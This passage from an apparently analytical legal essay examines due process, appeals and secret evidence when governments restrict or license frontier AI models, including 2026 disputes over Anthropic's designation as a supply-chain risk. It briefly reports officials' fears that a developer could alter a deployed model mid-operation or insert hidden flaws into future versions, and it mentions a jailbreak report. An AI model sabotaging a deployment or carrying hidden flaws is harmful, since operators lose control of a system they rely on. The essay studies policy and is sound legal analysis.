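If a deadline passes without a decision, temporary permission is a sensible default for most remote uses, because a developer can cut off remote access within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the restriction on publishing them should continue while the case moves automatically to a senior official who also has a short deadline.

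An endless wait isn't justified, even for a dangerous model. In the weights example, delay costs $100,000 a day, so after 100 days the total would reach $10 million, equal to the expected harm of release. The default outcome when a deadline passes also affects how long officials take. If their silence keeps a model off the market, they have less reason to finish in 30 days.

### Emergencies

Officials can't wait for a hearing when they learn that criminals are using a model to break into hospitals. BIS can already revoke any export license without notice. An AI rule could allow an immediate restriction but require written reasons within three days and a hearing within 10. The restriction would lapse after 21 days unless a second, more senior official renewed it based on evidence from the hearing. Lutnick's June 12 letter had no such limit.

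The default should favor the developer here because the government has already restricted the model without hearing from the developer. For the same reason, only the developer should be able to pause the deadline. The rule would also have to cap the number of renewals and forbid a new emergency order based on the same facts, or officials could keep a temporary restriction in place for years.

Sometimes the applicant is the one facing an emergency. BIS has a fast lane for exports urgently needed to protect national security, life or property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security, safety*. The exporter adds a brief justification to its application and emails a special address. Similarly, a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack might need a restricted AI model within hours. Officials could give it access for a week, with full logging,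 and do a full review of the request afterward. Some applicants would call routine requests urgent, so anyone who invented an emergency should lose access immediately and be barred from the fast lane.

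## What due process requires before an exemption is refused or withdrawn

The US Constitution sometimes requires an agency to give applicants a hearing even if the agency's own rules don't promise one. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process, which concerns how officials decide, requires notice and a fair chance to respond. Judges first ask whether any liberty or property was at stake, then decide how much process was due. If none was at stake, the Constitution lets officials refuse a request without hearing from the applicant.

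### Applicants and holders

The leading case is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A Wisconsin state university hired David Roth to teach for one year, then declined to rehire him and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university didn't have to give one. Roth had no property in a job nobody had promised him, because property in a public benefit requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which must come from a source such as a statute or contract, and needing the benefit badly isn't enough. The Court added in *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that nobody is entitled to something officials may grant or deny at their discretion.

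A hospital asking for its first access to a restricted model therefore has a weak due process claim. The claim would be stronger if a statute required officials to approve every hospital that met listed conditions, since some appeals courts have found an entitlement in similar wording. But the Supreme Court remarked in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants, as distinct from people already receiving a benefit, have such an entitlement.

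People who already hold a license usually get much more protection than applicants. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a girl rode her bicycle into the car of an uninsured Georgia clergyman whose ministry required him to drive between three rural communities. The state suspended his driving license because he hadn't posted security for her family's $5,000 claim, and it refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give him a hearing on that question before suspending his license, since a license, once issued, can become essential to earning a living.

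A hearing doesn't always have to come before a suspension. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug, and in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension because the laboratory result gave officials good reason to act. It still ruled for the trainer because state law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing afterward, so he could have served the whole 15 days before anyone considered his side. Like the laboratory result, a reliable report of a jailbreak may justify suspending a developer's exemption immediately, but the developer should still get a hearing before the suspension has done its damage.

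The wording of an exemption affects whether its holder has a property interest that due process protects. Holders whose permission officials can end at any time, as with BIS's vehicle authorizations and the list of approved Mythos 5 users, have little more claim to one than Roth had. If a rule instead lets officials revoke an exemption only for specified causes, the holder probably has a property interest, and the agency can't avoid a hearing by leaving it out of the rule. The Court settled that point in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a case about a security guard whom Ohio law protected from dismissal without cause.

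Officials don't owe individual hearings when they make a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. A published restriction on every model above some threshold probably wouldn't require individual hearings either. The letter of June 12, 2026 differs because it named one developer and two models. Anthropic was also already lawfully selling one of the models to customers with contracts, so it stood to lose more than a hope of future permission. No court ruled on these points.

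### Public accusations

Someone without a property interest may still have a liberty claim. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government must provide due process if it damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. The Supreme Court applied this idea in 1971 to a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor.

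In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit required notice and a chance to respond in a case about a security blacklist. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its list of "Chinese military companies", which made Hesai ineligible for some federal contracts and financial support. According to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026), a Chinese news report, three judges unanimously held that the department should first have notified the company, shown it the unclassified material and let it respond. The government argued that the error was harmless, but the judges said nobody could presume a response would have changed nothing when Hesai had never had the chance to make one. Citing national security and foreign policy, they still left the company on the list while the department reconsidered.

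Under this doctrine, a company may get a hearing if officials publicly call it a security threat, but probably won't if they quietly leave it off a list of trusted partners, because nobody has damaged its reputation. Foreign applicants are often worse off, since a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally has no due-process rights.

### How much process is enough

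Once a protected interest is at stake, judges use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure is due. They weigh the private interest that the decision affects, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

The Supreme Court found no due process violation when officials ended George Eldridge's disability benefits without an in-person hearing. His case depended mostly on medical reports, officials had sent him a summary of the evidence and invited a written reply, and he would have received full back payment if he later won. A developer usually can't recover the sales it loses when officials wrongly take its model off the market, so an early hearing is more valuable to it than it was to Eldridge. But test results and customer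 records are documents, so a written exchange may work as well for the developer as it did for him.

The test is easier to apply with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose officials want to restrict a model and have a 20% chance of being wrong about the danger. The developer loses $1 million each day the model is restricted, and a mistaken restriction lasts 30 days unless a hearing corrects it. A hearing takes three days to arrange, and one held before the decision would catch half the mistakes.

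| Procedure | Developer's expected loss from mistakes | Expected harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing first, then restriction | $3 million | 2.4 times the daily harm |
| Restriction first, hearing catches half of mistakes | $3.3 million | None |
| Restriction first, hearing catches a tenth of mistakes | $5.5 million | None |
| Restriction with no hearing | $6 million | None |

With an 80% chance that the danger is real, the expected harm from waiting three days is 80% of the harm a dangerous model would do in that time. If officials are as open to persuasion after a restriction as before, a prompt later hearing costs the developer only $300,000 more than an earlier one, and restricting first is better whenever a dangerous model does more than $125,000 of harm a day. If officials are already committed to the restriction and will correct only one mistake in ten, restricting first is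 justified only when that harm exceeds about $1 million a day. A later hearing is therefore a good substitute for an earlier one only if the person conducting it has an open mind.

### Notice and a chance to correct under the APA

Congress has given license holders some protection that doesn't depend on the Constitution. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a license must first tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify it. The agency must then give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The Act defines "license" to include a "statutory exemption or other form of permission", so an exemption under an AI statute would most likely count.

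For a hospital that let an unauthorized contractor use a restricted model, the chance to correct the violation could matter more than a hearing. The hospital could cut off the contractor, change its passwords and keep its access to the model. The right to correct doesn't apply to willful violations or when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and an agency can often make the safety argument when a model can break into computer networks. A well-drafted AI rule would specify what officials must find before they use that exception.

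Section 558(c) also protects holders whose licenses are about to expire. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the license stays in force until the agency decides, so the agency can't end it just by ignoring the application. First-time applicants have much less protection. The agency must decide on their applications within a reasonable time, and under section 555(e) it must briefly state its grounds for a refusal.

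These requirements do not apply to most export license decisions, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export-control work from those sections of the APA. Section 558(c) therefore does not require BIS to warn a license holder or let it fix a problem. Congress could change this for AI models alone, perhaps by requiring BIS to give notice and a few days to correct the problem, except in a documented emergency.

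### The wind farms in *Ralls*

The most useful precedent for a security decision about one company is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls was an American corporation whose two Chinese owners were executives in the Sany group, which makes wind turbines. In March 2012 it bought four small companies developing wind farms in north-central Oregon, in and around airspace the US Navy used for training. Ralls didn't notify CFIUS beforehand, and the law didn't require it to.

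That June, after the purchase, Ralls filed a notice with CFIUS. CFIUS ordered it to stop construction and restricted its access to the sites, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the four companies. Ralls had answered questions and given CFIUS officials a presentation, but nobody had told it what the danger was or shown it any evidence.

The government argued that Ralls had knowingly taken this risk by completing the purchase without clearance. In 2014, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson rejected that argument for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel because Ralls already owned the companies under state law when the President acted. Applying *Mathews*, she held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it. Its earlier meetings with CFIUS didn't provide that opportunity because a company can't answer concerns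 that officials haven't disclosed.

The ruling didn't entitle Ralls to the classified evidence or require a hearing in person, and the judges didn't question the President's view of the risk. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), they sent the case back with instructions to give Ralls the due process it had been denied, and left its other claims to the lower court. The parties settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms had been a threat.

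If a court had applied *Ralls* to the June 12 letter, the obvious document to disclose would have been Amazon's report on the jailbreak, assuming it was unclassified. Anthropic's later tests of other models bore directly on whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Officials could have had Anthropic's response, including those results, before the shutdown, or within a few days after it if they couldn't safely wait.

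### Security clearances and telecom licenses

Two older Supreme Court cases about security clearances support different conclusions. One, *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), concerned William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and manager at a defense contractor. He lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations, and then lost his job. Officials had relied on statements from informants he never met and couldn't question. The Court ruled for him without deciding the constitutional question, because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorized the Defense Department to end someone's career that way. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing, and a qualified right to question witnesses.

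In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing criminal convictions and past drinking problems. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the substance of the denial. It reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that the agency responsible for the secrets should judge who might reveal them. But the Navy had told Egan its reasons and let him respond, so the case supports deferring to officials' predictions more than it supports letting them decide without hearing from the person.

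Officials could argue that an exemption for a dangerous model resembles a security clearance, since they have to predict which users they can trust. The comparison works quite well for access to the government's classified benchmark, but less well for a commercial model, because a clearance lets someone see the government's own secrets, while the model belongs to the developer. Ralls's wind farms were also private property, and Henderson treated them as such.

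*China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022) is a closer precedent for withdrawing permission from a company. China Telecom's American subsidiary had held FCC authorizations for years when, in April 2020, security agencies recommended that the FCC revoke them. The agencies cited the Chinese government's control over the subsidiary's parent and the subsidiary's breaches of promises to US officials. The FCC told the company why it was considering revocation and took more than one round of written submissions before revoking the authorizations in October 2021. The company argued that it should have had a live hearing before an independent judge. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the company hadn't identified a factual dispute that live testimony would help to resolve. The unclassified evidence was also enough to support the decision, so there was little reason to dispute the classified evidence.

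If officials revoked an AI developer's exemption over weak security, the developer could expect treatment similar to China Telecom's. A written exchange would normally be enough, but the developer might need to question a witness if the case rested on a disputed conversation. China Telecom also had about 18 months to make its case, and the FCC considered its replies before acting.

### The first ruling on the Pentagon's ban

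The Pentagon gave Anthropic no such chance before banning its products. The company had let the military use Claude for most purposes but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no military contractor could do business with the company, and added, "This decision is final." In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in two separate courts.

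On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled on one designation and the February orders in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. She found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine. The government had called the company an adversary and a danger to American lives, and had barred it from competing for federal work. Anthropic estimated that the ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

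Lin found a serious risk of error because the department's whole analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's post. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department tests every new version before using it. The government eventually stopped defending the claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might put hidden flaws in a future version. Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

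Lin also saw no urgency. The department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have waited for Anthropic's reply before acting on its fear about future versions. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Secrecy did not prevent notice or disclosure either, since the government later filed the entire record in public. Citing *Ralls* and the Hesai decision, she held that the department should have given notice, disclosed its unclassified material and accepted at least a written response before it acted.

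Besides the due process violation, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and that the designation didn't fit the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Because the faults went beyond procedure, she set the designation aside, whereas the judges in the Hesai case had left Hesai's designation in place. Her ruling doesn't force the military to buy Claude, and the department may still lawfully end its contracts.

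### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the other designation

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the department had chosen this measure over a milder one because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

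In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the department's designation of Anthropic on September 25. The statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, but lets an agency postpone those steps for an urgent national security interest. The department used that exception in March. It sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, received a response, and refused on June 3 to reconsider.

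Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic after the exclusion. The majority considered any mistake in claiming urgency harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost.

The majority also read the evidence differently from Lin. It accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department couldn't keep using old versions forever. Section 4713 covers risk from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary, so Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. A hearing about the kill switch could have defeated Michael's main argument without resolving this broader one.

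Henderson, who had written the opinion in *Ralls*, dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers deceptive, subversive acts. In her view, Congress didn't mean the word to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

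| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Company's chance to respond under the statute | None | 30 days beforehand, unless urgent |
| Evidence shown to Anthropic | After it sued | On March 19, with a chance to reply |
| Urgency | Not shown | Justified acting first |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | No causal link |
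| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the judges disagreed about whether the same events left the department time to question Anthropic.

Lin's answer on urgency is more convincing. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating a new contract, so it could surely have waited a few days for a written reply. The department's best defense is that the removal period reflected how hard Claude was to replace, not how safe it was to use, and that American forces had just gone to war with Iran. Even so, Hegseth could have barred new uses of Claude for a week while he waited for the reply.

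The majority makes a stronger point when it says that Anthropic was eventually heard, which distinguishes the case from Hesai's. But Hegseth had already publicly announced that the decision was final, so his refusal to reconsider in June is poor evidence of what he, or a less committed official, would have decided in February after reading Anthropic's reply. The simplest remedy for an AI exemption process is to have a different official conduct any hearing held after the decision.

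### The appeals

Anthropic is still excluded despite its victory before Lin, because the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed in support (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

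In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20 while the petition was pending, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). A final ruling on either designation, including whether a hearing should have come first, could take years.

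### When a license to release a model might restrict speech

Lin and the D.C. Circuit considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. A different First Amendment argument could apply even if officials were not retaliating against a developer. Judges are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak, so if releasing a model counts as speech, an AI licensing system would have to meet much stricter procedural standards than *Mathews* sets.

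The strictest requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore exhibitor showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing procedure was unconstitutional. A film censor must either issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected, and the court has to decide promptly. Under this rule, a developer would never have to sue to get an answer, and officials couldn't keep its model off the market for long by failing to respond.

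*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerns the standard for granting permits rather than the time allowed for a decision. An Ohio city let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable". The Court struck this down by four votes to three, without requiring that the mayor first refuse someone a permit. A newspaper that needs a permit every year may soften its criticism of the mayor, and nobody could prove why. Lutnick's "appropriate safeguards" standard is about as open-ended as the mayor's, and a developer that expects to need approval for its next model has the same reason to hold back criticism.

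Some courts have treated source code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

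The strongest counterargument is that a restriction on a hacking tool targets what the tool does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the unlocking. Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than source code does, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading code but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Whether a model's answers are speech is also unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even when a permit rule does restrict speech, the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a rule unrelated to content needs adequate standards but not the full *Freedman* procedure.

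A restriction limited to a model's ability to break into networks would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Judges would ask whether it served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. The June 12 letter would have been harder to defend on the second question, because it stopped people from using Fable 5 to write essays as well as exploits. If officials withheld an exemption because they disliked a model's answers about politics, they would be deciding which ideas people may read, and *Freedman* and *Lakewood* would apply with much greater force.

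## Appeals when part of the evidence is secret

In ordinary licensing, both sides see the same evidence. Security decisions often rest partly on closed evidence, which the official or judge sees but the applicant doesn't. The value of an appeal then depends on who may read that evidence and whether a court can hear the case.

### Who can review a refusal

The simplest appeal goes back to the office that made the decision. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, handles appeals this way when it freezes a company's assets. According to *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026), a sanctioned company can petition to be removed from the sanctions list by arguing that the evidence was too weak or that circumstances have changed, or by proposing a fix, such as the resignation of a suspect director. OFAC replies in writing, and the company can petition again if it loses. This kind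 of appeal would suit a hosting company that lost its AI exemption over one contractor, since it could drop the contractor. It works badly when officials got the facts wrong, because they would have to admit their own mistake.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's actions 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary can refuse to hold a hearing, may consider information from any source, and must give written reasons within a "reasonable time". The decision is final, and the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary pauses it. Some of the bureau's most serious decisions cannot be appealed this way, including refusals to take a company off the Entity List.

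Part 756 may not have covered Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic, because the rule applies to actions by BIS and the letter came from the Secretary. If the rule did cover the letter, Anthropic would have had to ask an Under Secretary to overrule the Secretary.

The Commerce Department has a better appeal rule for private imaging satellites. Under *15 C.F.R. § 960.18*, an operator can appeal to the Secretary over a refusal, a license condition or the department's failure to decide on time. The operator has to show a clear factual error, or that the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. An AI rule could copy the right to appeal a missed deadline, which BIS's appeal procedure doesn't mention.

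An independent tribunal can hear the appeal outside the department. President Biden created one in 2022, the Data Protection Review Court. It hears complaints from people in Europe and other approved places who think American agencies have collected their data unlawfully. Its judges come from outside the government, hold security clearances and read the classified file, and the agencies must obey their rulings. But the person who complained gets the same short reply whether or not the judges found a violation. An applicant for an AI exemption would at least need to know whether it had won, and why.

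| Reviewer | Who may appeal | Time | Record | What the reviewer can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same office (OFAC) | Sanctioned person or company | No fixed deadline for a decision | The petition and OFAC's own information | Removal from the list |
| Separate official (BIS appeal) | Anyone "directly and adversely affected" | 45 days to appeal; "reasonable time" to decide | Written statement, BIS's file and other information | Reversal, modification or a pause |
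| Independent tribunal (Data Protection Review Court) | Person whose complaint an intelligence official has already reviewed | 60 days to appeal | Classified file | Binding correction |
| Court | Anyone with standing, if no statute bars the claim | Usually months | Agency's record, with secret parts for the judge alone | Suspension, cancellation or a new decision |

### Limits on going to court

Judges are the most independent reviewers, but Congress has kept many security decisions away from them. The U.S. Code exempts export-control work from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that let courts set aside arbitrary or unsupported decisions.

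A company can still claim that BIS acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. Under Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Congress must not have expressly ruled out the claim, the company must have no other way to get its statutory argument reviewed, and BIS must have plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory limit. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute isn't enough. Katsas quoted an earlier decision that compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

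Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labor, which the company denied. Changji argued that the statute's instruction to list security threats covered only certain purposes, such as stopping weapons proliferation, and not human rights. The D.C. Circuit thought the company would probably lose, because another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute and nothing clearly forbade the listing. Judge Katsas also doubted that a company could bring an ultra vires claim over BIS's failure to follow its own regulations.

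This standard could have decided a challenge to the June 12 letter. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges conducting ordinary APA review have had to choose the best reading of a statute for themselves, and BIS's guidance suggested that remote use of a model isn't an export. Under ultra vires review, the government could have won with a worse reading if the statute didn't clearly rule it out. A claim that Commerce had skipped a mandatory interagency process might have done better, but only if the statute clearly required that process before an interim control.

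The CFIUS statute also bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. Since 2018, it has required other challenges to CFIUS actions to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and Ralls used one to win the right to see unclassified evidence. The Supreme Court had set the precedent in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which involved a CIA employee dismissed after telling the agency he was gay. The statute let the CIA's director dismiss any employee whose removal the director thought advisable, so the Court wouldn't review the dismissal under the APA. But it allowed his constitutional claims to proceed because Congress hadn't clearly excluded them.

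A company that is denied its first exemption will often have no constitutional claim, because it has no property or liberty interest at stake. It would then have to rely on an ultra vires claim.

Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that 10 U.S.C. 3252, one of the statutes behind the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, bars review only when the government restricts disclosure of its decision. They argued that Hegseth would have trouble using that bar because he had published his reasons on social media. An official who had kept those reasons private would have been better protected. Congress shouldn't copy this limit into an AI statute, because it gives officials a reason to keep a weak case secret.

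### What judges do when they can review

Donohue argues that ordinary administrative law applies to security agencies, contrary to common belief. She finds hundreds of cases in which people used the Administrative Procedure Act against these agencies, and argues that courts have read the Act's exceptions for military and foreign affairs more narrowly over time. In 1995, for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat guards at a nuclear weapons site as part of a "military function", because the same reasoning would also cover the window washers. In 2021 a judge in Washington suspended the Defense Department's designations of two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung.

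The executive branch is trying to widen the exceptions. In March 2025, the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border are foreign affairs functions. Donohue expects courts to resist this, but she relies more on examples than on success rates. The exemption for export controls is also a separate act of Congress, which judges can't narrow in the same way. Her findings are more encouraging for an AI exemption process that Congress places under a new statute with normal APA review than for one run through BIS.

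Even in normal review, courts don't demand much factual support. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the case of a drone maker on the same Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" as Hesai. The judges asked whether the listing had "substantial evidence" behind it, meaning enough to satisfy a reasonable person. The department based its finding that DJI received help from China's military planners on a news article, which reported that a Chinese agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 technology centers and that such centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any through that program, but the judges accepted the department's inference.

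DJI had more success challenging a finding whose explanation was entirely secret. Officials had blacked out everything except the heading in the report's section on how DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the secret version, piecing together reasons from the rest of the department's report and the government's legal arguments. Judge Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, held that a court may uphold a decision only on the agency's own reasons. The trial judge must now read the secret pages or find another lawful way to resolve the issue, and may consider giving DJI or its lawyers some access.

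The company also complained that the department hadn't listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which the company said were similar. Garcia replied that the department had never considered them and needn't investigate every comparable company before listing one. He distinguished a case in which financial regulators had approved two bitcoin products and refused a third without explaining the difference. A refused AI applicant could make the same argument about unexplained different treatment if officials had already exempted a similar company and the applicant knew about the decision.

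### Five ways to handle closed evidence

Suppose officials refuse an exemption to a company that hosts a restricted model for hospitals. According to a secret report, one of its engineers gave a foreign hacking group an administrator's password in March. The company might have records showing that the engineer left in January, but it won't look for them unless it knows roughly what the report alleges.

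In the United States, the judge usually reads the report without showing it to the applicant. BIS's rules allow this for any classified evidence behind an export decision. This keeps the report secret, and the judge can notice if it is vague or doesn't support the refusal. But the judge has no personnel records and no reason to ask about the engineer's last day at work.

An unclassified summary helps the company respond to secret evidence. *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012) involved an Oregon charity whose assets OFAC had frozen over suspected links to terrorism. OFAC had told the charity only one of its three reasons. The Ninth Circuit held that due process required more notice, and that OFAC should have reduced the unfairness of using classified evidence by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. The charity still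 lost that part of the case because the judges decided that it couldn't have changed the result even with these protections. The D.C. Circuit refused to make that assumption about Hesai, which is the safer approach because a judge who has heard only one side can't easily know what the other would have said.

Summaries of secret evidence vary greatly in usefulness. The hosting company would learn almost nothing from "concerns about personnel", but "an employee gave a foreign group access in early 2026" would lead it to check its logs and would probably not reveal who informed the government.

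A lawyer with a security clearance can read the report itself. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have worked with classified evidence for years, in secure facilities and under court orders not to share it with their clients. The hosting company's lawyer couldn't mention the engineer, but could ask for every staff departure and password change since the previous summer, and would spot the January date. But the government decides which lawyers get a clearance, few have one, and a small company may not be able to afford a lawyer who does.

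When part of the evidence is secret, Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared barristers appointed to represent the interests of the person who can't see it. A special advocate reads the closed evidence and can argue that officials should disclose more of it or that it is wrong. But after reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. A person who has heard only vague accusations beforehand can't give the advocate much information to help challenge the evidence.

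The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the use of secret evidence in *Home Secretary v. AF (No 3)* (2009). The case concerned control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts without a criminal trial. Following the European Court of Human Rights, the judges held that a suspect must get enough information about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If officials won't disclose that much, they can't rely on the allegations, however strong the secret evidence is. The Home Secretary ended the orders against AF and another man rather than disclose more.

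This minimum disclosure isn't required in every British case. In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he sued for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that he wasn't automatically entitled to it, since he was seeking compensation and his liberty wasn't at stake. A company that is denied an AI license might have an equally weak claim.

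The European Union's Court of Justice has applied a similar rule to less drastic decisions. In *ZZ v. Home Secretary* (2013), a dual French and Algerian citizen challenged Britain's refusal to let him back into the country. The Court held that he must always be told the essence of the grounds against him, but that officials could withhold the evidence itself if they convinced a judge that disclosure would harm security.

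Its ruling a few weeks later in *Commission v. Kadi* (Kadi II) dealt with proof. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a United Nations terrorism list. The Court required at least one reason for the freeze with a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and placed the burden of proof on the EU's authorities. They could show secret material to the judges alone, but the Court would disregard anything they withheld from the judges too. Kadi won because the authorities had relied on a UN committee's summary without having the evidence behind it, and could produce almost nothing to support the allegations. An AI regulator that relies on an intelligence agency's one-paragraph warning could find itself in the same position.

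| Procedure | Who reads the secret report | What the hosting company learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Judge | Possibly nothing | Nobody can correct the facts |
| Unclassified summary | Judge | As much as officials choose to include | The summary may be too vague |
| Cleared lawyer | Judge and company's lawyer | Only what the lawyer's questions suggest | Cost, and government control of clearances |
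| Special advocate with AF minimum | Judge and special advocate | Enough to give instructions | Officials may have to drop a true allegation |
| EU rule | Judge | The essence of the grounds | Same, and the company has no lawyer in the closed part |

The best combination for AI exemptions is probably a minimum summary of the secret evidence and a security-cleared lawyer, paid for by the government if the applicant can't afford one. The applicant can use the summary to search its own records, and the lawyer can tell the judge if the summary is misleading.

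### Leaks and sources

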